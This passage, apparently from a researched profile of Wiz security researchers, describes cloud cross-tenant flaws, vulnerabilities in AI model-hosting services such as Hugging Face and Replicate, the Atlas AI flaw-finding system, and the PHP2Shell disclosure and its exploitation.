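Wiz advised providers to put at least one strong barrier around anything a tenant can control, and to treat everything inside it as untrusted. The barrier should enclose as little as possible, so that powerful credentials and internal systems stay outside. In Cosmos DB, the gateway that ran customers' queries could reach a key to every account. PEACH had warned against sharing keys this way more than two years before Wiz reported the flaw.

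### More openness, similar flaws

Microsoft was more open about Cosmos DB in 2026 than it had been about ExtraReplica, which never received a CVE. On the day Wiz published CosmosEscape, Microsoft issued a CVE for a Cosmos DB flaw with a severity score of 10, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66803* (2026). The record does not name CosmosEscape, but the date and product make it very likely that the flaw is the same.

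The description is a single sentence, and at least one reader misunderstood the situation. In a social media post from 2 August, shown by Intruder, the reader told people that there was no patch yet and that they should act immediately. Microsoft had already finished the fix, and customers didn't need to do anything.

It is harder to say whether the cloud became safer. The number of published flaws is a poor measure, because more people now look for them and Microsoft announces more of them. The two Cosmos DB flaws offer a more direct comparison. Microsoft fixed the immediate problem quickly both times, but more than four years after ChaosDB, the service still had a secret that gave access to other tenants' accounts, this time to all of them.

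Other services also had serious weaknesses. In *Azure's Weakest Link*, Gulbrandsrud (2026) described five ways to cross between tenants through one Azure system, which together earned him $200,000. Hackread reported in January 2026 that a flaw Wiz found in an Amazon service for building software had put Amazon's main cloud control panel at risk.

Kovacs (2026), in *Azure Flaw Exploited to Target Secrets at Norwegian Energy Firms*, reported that attackers had also used an Azure flaw to target secrets at companies including Equinor before Microsoft fixed it. As with ChaosDB, victims need to hear about such a flaw even after the provider has fixed it.

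## Why did the team turn to AI, and what did it find?

By 2024, Wiz's researchers had spent about three years looking for ways to cross between tenants, and a new kind of shared service, *AI-as-a-service*, was growing fast. These cloud services store and run AI models for many customers. Large models need powerful graphics chips (GPUs), which many companies rent instead of buying. Wiz reported that more than 70% of cloud environments already contained AI services.

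AI models are often stored in *pickle*, a Python file format that can run code when the file is loaded. A provider that runs customers' pickle models may therefore be running strangers' programs on machines that other customers share. The researchers had needed a bug to run their own code in Azure's PostgreSQL service, but with an AI service they could do it by uploading a model.

### Hugging Face

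Hugging Face runs one of the best-known websites for sharing AI models. Tamari, Tzadik, Ohfeld, Shustin and Hillai Ben-Sasson studied its services and published their results in April 2024. They found one weakness in the machines that ran models and another in the system that built customers' applications.

Visitors can try out a model on the site, and Hugging Face's computers do the *inference*, which means using a trained model to produce an answer. The researchers altered a copy of GPT-2, an old language model, to run their code when the service loaded it, and uploaded it as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked those it considered dangerous, but it still ran them.

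The researchers' code ran in a container on machines that Hugging Face rented from Amazon. The container should have had only a few permissions of its own, but it could contact an internal Amazon service that gives each machine its identity, which let it act as the machine itself. ChaosDB had depended on a very similar mistake. With the machine's permissions, the researchers could list the other containers in the group and obtain secrets that gave them further access.

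Wiz concluded that it could have reached other customers' private models. The researchers obtained the secrets and proved that they could move through the system, but they did not describe opening anyone else's model. They recommended a setting that stops containers from contacting Amazon's identity service. Wiz called the weakness a common insecure default and had already used it as a puzzle in a public hacking contest. Because Hugging Face served its customers from Amazon's cloud, the default put those customers at risk, though they may never have dealt with Amazon.

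The other weakness was in Spaces, where customers publish small AI applications. Hugging Face builds a container from instructions the customer supplies. The researchers found that the finished applications were well isolated, but the build stage was less so. Build machines could connect to an internal store of container images shared by many customers, and Hugging Face had not limited what each customer could do there. An attacker could have replaced other customers' images with altered ones, much as in Hell's Keychain. Wiz advised requiring a login even for internal image stores.

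### Why Hugging Face kept pickle

Hugging Face published its own account at the same time and said it had resolved all the issues connected with the attack. It said it had not banned pickle because developers still used the format often, in many cases for low-risk work or tests, and found it more familiar and convenient than the safe alternative. The company considered a ban and doing nothing, but chose to allow pickle with precautions "for now".

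Those precautions include automatic scans, warning labels and stronger isolation of the areas where models run. Hugging Face also promotes Safetensors, a file format that its engineer Nicolas Patry developed as a secure replacement for pickle. The company did not rule out dropping pickle later, and complained that large technology and security firms had been "largely silent" on solutions and had left it to do most of the work.

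This compromise makes sense for the provider if the separation is strong. A ban on pickle would have blocked the researchers' first route but not their second, because Spaces exists to run customers' code. Someone who downloads a model to an ordinary laptop has no such separation, and a warning label may be their only protection.

Hugging Face had also become a Wiz customer, which both companies mentioned in their posts. That relationship gave both companies a reason to describe the episode as a success. It isn't much reason to doubt that the flaws were real, since Hugging Face had little to gain by admitting to flaws it didn't have.

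### From one provider to many

Wiz found similar problems at other companies. In May 2024 it reported a flaw in Replicate, another service that runs customers' models. A malicious model could reach a shared queue that handled requests from all of Replicate's customers. An attacker could have read those requests and changed the answers customers received. The main worry at Hugging Face had been theft of models, but this flaw could have given customers false answers even when the model they used was sound.

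Ben-Sasson described a flaw in SAP AI Core that July. AI Core lets customers of SAP, a business software company, train and run models on their own data. The researchers used an ordinary training job to gain administrator rights over the system, and could reach the credentials customers had stored there for their accounts with Amazon, Microsoft and others. AI services often need such credentials to fetch training data, so a break-in can spread to those accounts.

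Both of those flaws belonged to a single provider, which could fix them for everyone. In September 2024 Tamari, Shustin and Andres Riancho published a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to NVIDIA's graphics chips. A malicious container could use the flaw to break out and take control of the host machine. Many AI providers use NVIDIA's chips and this toolkit, so the flaw weakened the barriers at all of them, however carefully they had built the rest of their services.

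NVIDIA released a fix the same month but had to patch a bypass in February 2025. In July 2025, Ohfeld and Tamari published another container escape in the same toolkit, naming it NVIDIAScape. Wiz estimated that it affected 37% of cloud environments. Every provider had to install the update itself, as Azure customers had to with OMIGOD. Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier between tenants and recommended adding a stronger one, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

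### Atlas, an AI that looks for flaws

By 2026 the team was also using AI to find flaws. Wiz's post *Atlas* describes the team's system, which consists of several AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. Wiz lists the post among Ohfeld's work.

Atlas first maps where outside data enters a program, where that data can travel and which dangerous operations it could reach. Several agents then search for weaknesses independently. When one suspects a flaw, a second agent argues that it is real, a third argues that it isn't, and a fourth decides. Finally, Atlas sets up a working copy of the program and tries to trigger the flaw. Wiz considers the argument between agents its best protection against false alarms.

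Wiz uses ordinary code, rather than a model, to move the work from one stage to the next. It found that current models were excellent at narrow tasks but unreliable when they had to manage a long investigation. It also uses different models for different stages and replaces them as better ones appear. Changes that seemed sensible to experienced researchers often had no effect or made the results worse, so the team tested each one against cases with known answers.

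Atlas solved 90.9% of the tasks in CyberGym, a public test of AI systems' security skills, and ranked first when Wiz announced it. But each task comes with the relevant code and a description of a known flaw, and the system only has to trigger that flaw. Wiz acknowledged that finding an unknown flaw is arguably harder and that no public test fully measures it.

Atlas found more than 200 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, which is a better sign of its ability. The software included the Linux kernel, Kubernetes, containerd and gVisor. The last three help cloud providers run containers or keep them apart, so a serious flaw in one could be as far-reaching as the NVIDIA flaws. Wiz is withholding details until the maintainers have fixes, and its total doesn't show how many flaws are serious. A flaw that Atlas can trigger might let an attacker take over a machine or only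 crash a program.

The most impressive results came from people working with the tool. One researcher used an early version to find a critical flaw in GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, and earned the largest bounty GitHub had ever paid. That version also helped with CosmosEscape.

Atlas was not yet commercially available at the time of the Black Hat 2026 conference, but Wiz was working to add it to its product. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, advised the team on Atlas, and Wiz named access to such work as one of its reasons for joining Google.

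### PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues announced flaws in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to produce pages (*PHP2Shell*, 2026). They say PHP powers 70% of all websites, including Wikipedia and those built with WordPress. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

When PHP ran out of memory or hit another fatal error partway through a visitor's request, it could leave damaged internal data behind instead of discarding everything connected with that request. The same running process might then use that data while serving someone else. An attacker could exploit this to read the process's memory, which might contain other visitors' passwords or the server's secret keys, or to run code on the server without logging in. Wiz reported four such bugs, grouped under two CVEs with severity scores of up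 to 9.2. At least one of them affected every PHP version released in the previous decade.

The post's title credits AI with uncovering the flaws, but the team praised the models most for helping turn them into a working attack. This meant combining several bugs, adapting the result to each target's memory layout, and doing a lot of testing. Tzadik and colleagues thought this was near the limit of what people could do unaided. With the models, they could produce working attacks on several applications in hours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* referred to a two-year-old bug that had "stumped human developers" and that researchers using AI turned into working attacks in two weeks. If so, people had already noticed at least one of the bugs without learning how dangerous it was.

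OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the flaws. An OpenAI programme, also called Patch the Planet, supported the work. Wiz found both flaws independently. OpenAI spent two months coordinating the response, PHP's volunteers and staff led the repairs, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared temporary protection for sites that could not update immediately. Two groups using AI had separately found the same old flaw, so attackers with good models might well have found it soon afterwards.

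Technical details leaked before PHP released its update, according to Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026), and people were reporting attempted attacks on the day of the release. The oldest PHP versions got no official fix.

### Was it one of the worst flaws in history?

Wiz ranked the findings among the most severe "in PHP, and arguably in software history". It compared them with Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two flaws in widely used software that alarmed the industry in 2014 and 2021. OpenAI called PHP2Shell "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

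The first days were calmer than those words suggested. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. Six days after the announcement, Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) wrote in Wiz's *PHP2Shell* that none of the attacks the company had seen had succeeded. The number of vulnerable machines Wiz could see on the internet had fallen by about 67%.

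Others had already seen successful attacks by then. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* that on 24 October, decoy servers run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded attackers running commands through one of the flaws. Karimi cautioned that the decoys' settings made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. Wiz's report accurately described what Wiz had observed, but those observations did not represent the whole internet well.

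The security company Dream described the most serious case, in which a suspected China-linked attacker combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take full control of 25 servers, three of them in an environment affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls visible online and narrowed them to 240 in four places that ran a suitable version of PHP. The attack took over only about one in ten of those.

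Dream also found Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and a hacking platform that used Chinese models on the attacker's systems. The style of the attacker's nearly 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them. None of this proves how much the models contributed, but the attacker had built a private version of a very difficult attack within days of the announcement. That fits the Wiz team's warning that software will be protected less and less by how difficult it is to attack.

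Early reports of damage need some caution. Palo Alto Networks first linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell but later withdrew the link, according to an update to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). On 27 October, Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that the feared mass attacks had not appeared.

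The repairs were incomplete. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including a gap in the original PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw, which could let an attacker run code when PHP turned stored data back into working objects. Pickle files are dangerous for the same reason. Wiz had warned in October that PHP probably contained more variants of the problem.

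PHP2Shell affected an exceptional number of websites, but the known harm up to late October does not support the claim that it was among the worst flaws in history. The warning may have limited that harm, since many organisations updated or disconnected their machines within a week, though nobody can count the attacks this prevented. The team knew how hard the attack was when it made the claim, and a more careful announcement would have distinguished the number of sites at risk from the number an attacker could realistically take over.

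### Tamari's views on AI

Tamari's statements on AI come mainly from posts written with colleagues. They cover the security of the computers that run AI and, more recently, what AI can do to other software. None of them is about catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In the Hugging Face study, Tamari and the other four researchers called for regulation and security practices for AI services similar to those for public cloud providers. Tamari discussed that work on Crying Out Cloud in April 2024. In its description of the episode, Wiz stresses the need for stronger security in AI services but does not quote Tamari. The claims about what Atlas will do for customers also come from Wiz.

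In the 2025 NVIDIAScape post, Ohfeld and Tamari wrote that discussion of AI security tended to focus on futuristic attacks carried out by AI, while old-fashioned flaws in the underlying infrastructure were the immediate threat. Fifteen months later, Tamari and three colleagues argued in the PHP2Shell post that AI was changing which old flaws attackers could use in practice. The two positions are compatible, because the PHP flaws were also old-fashioned mistakes in shared software, but by October 2026 people were already using AI to help build attacks.
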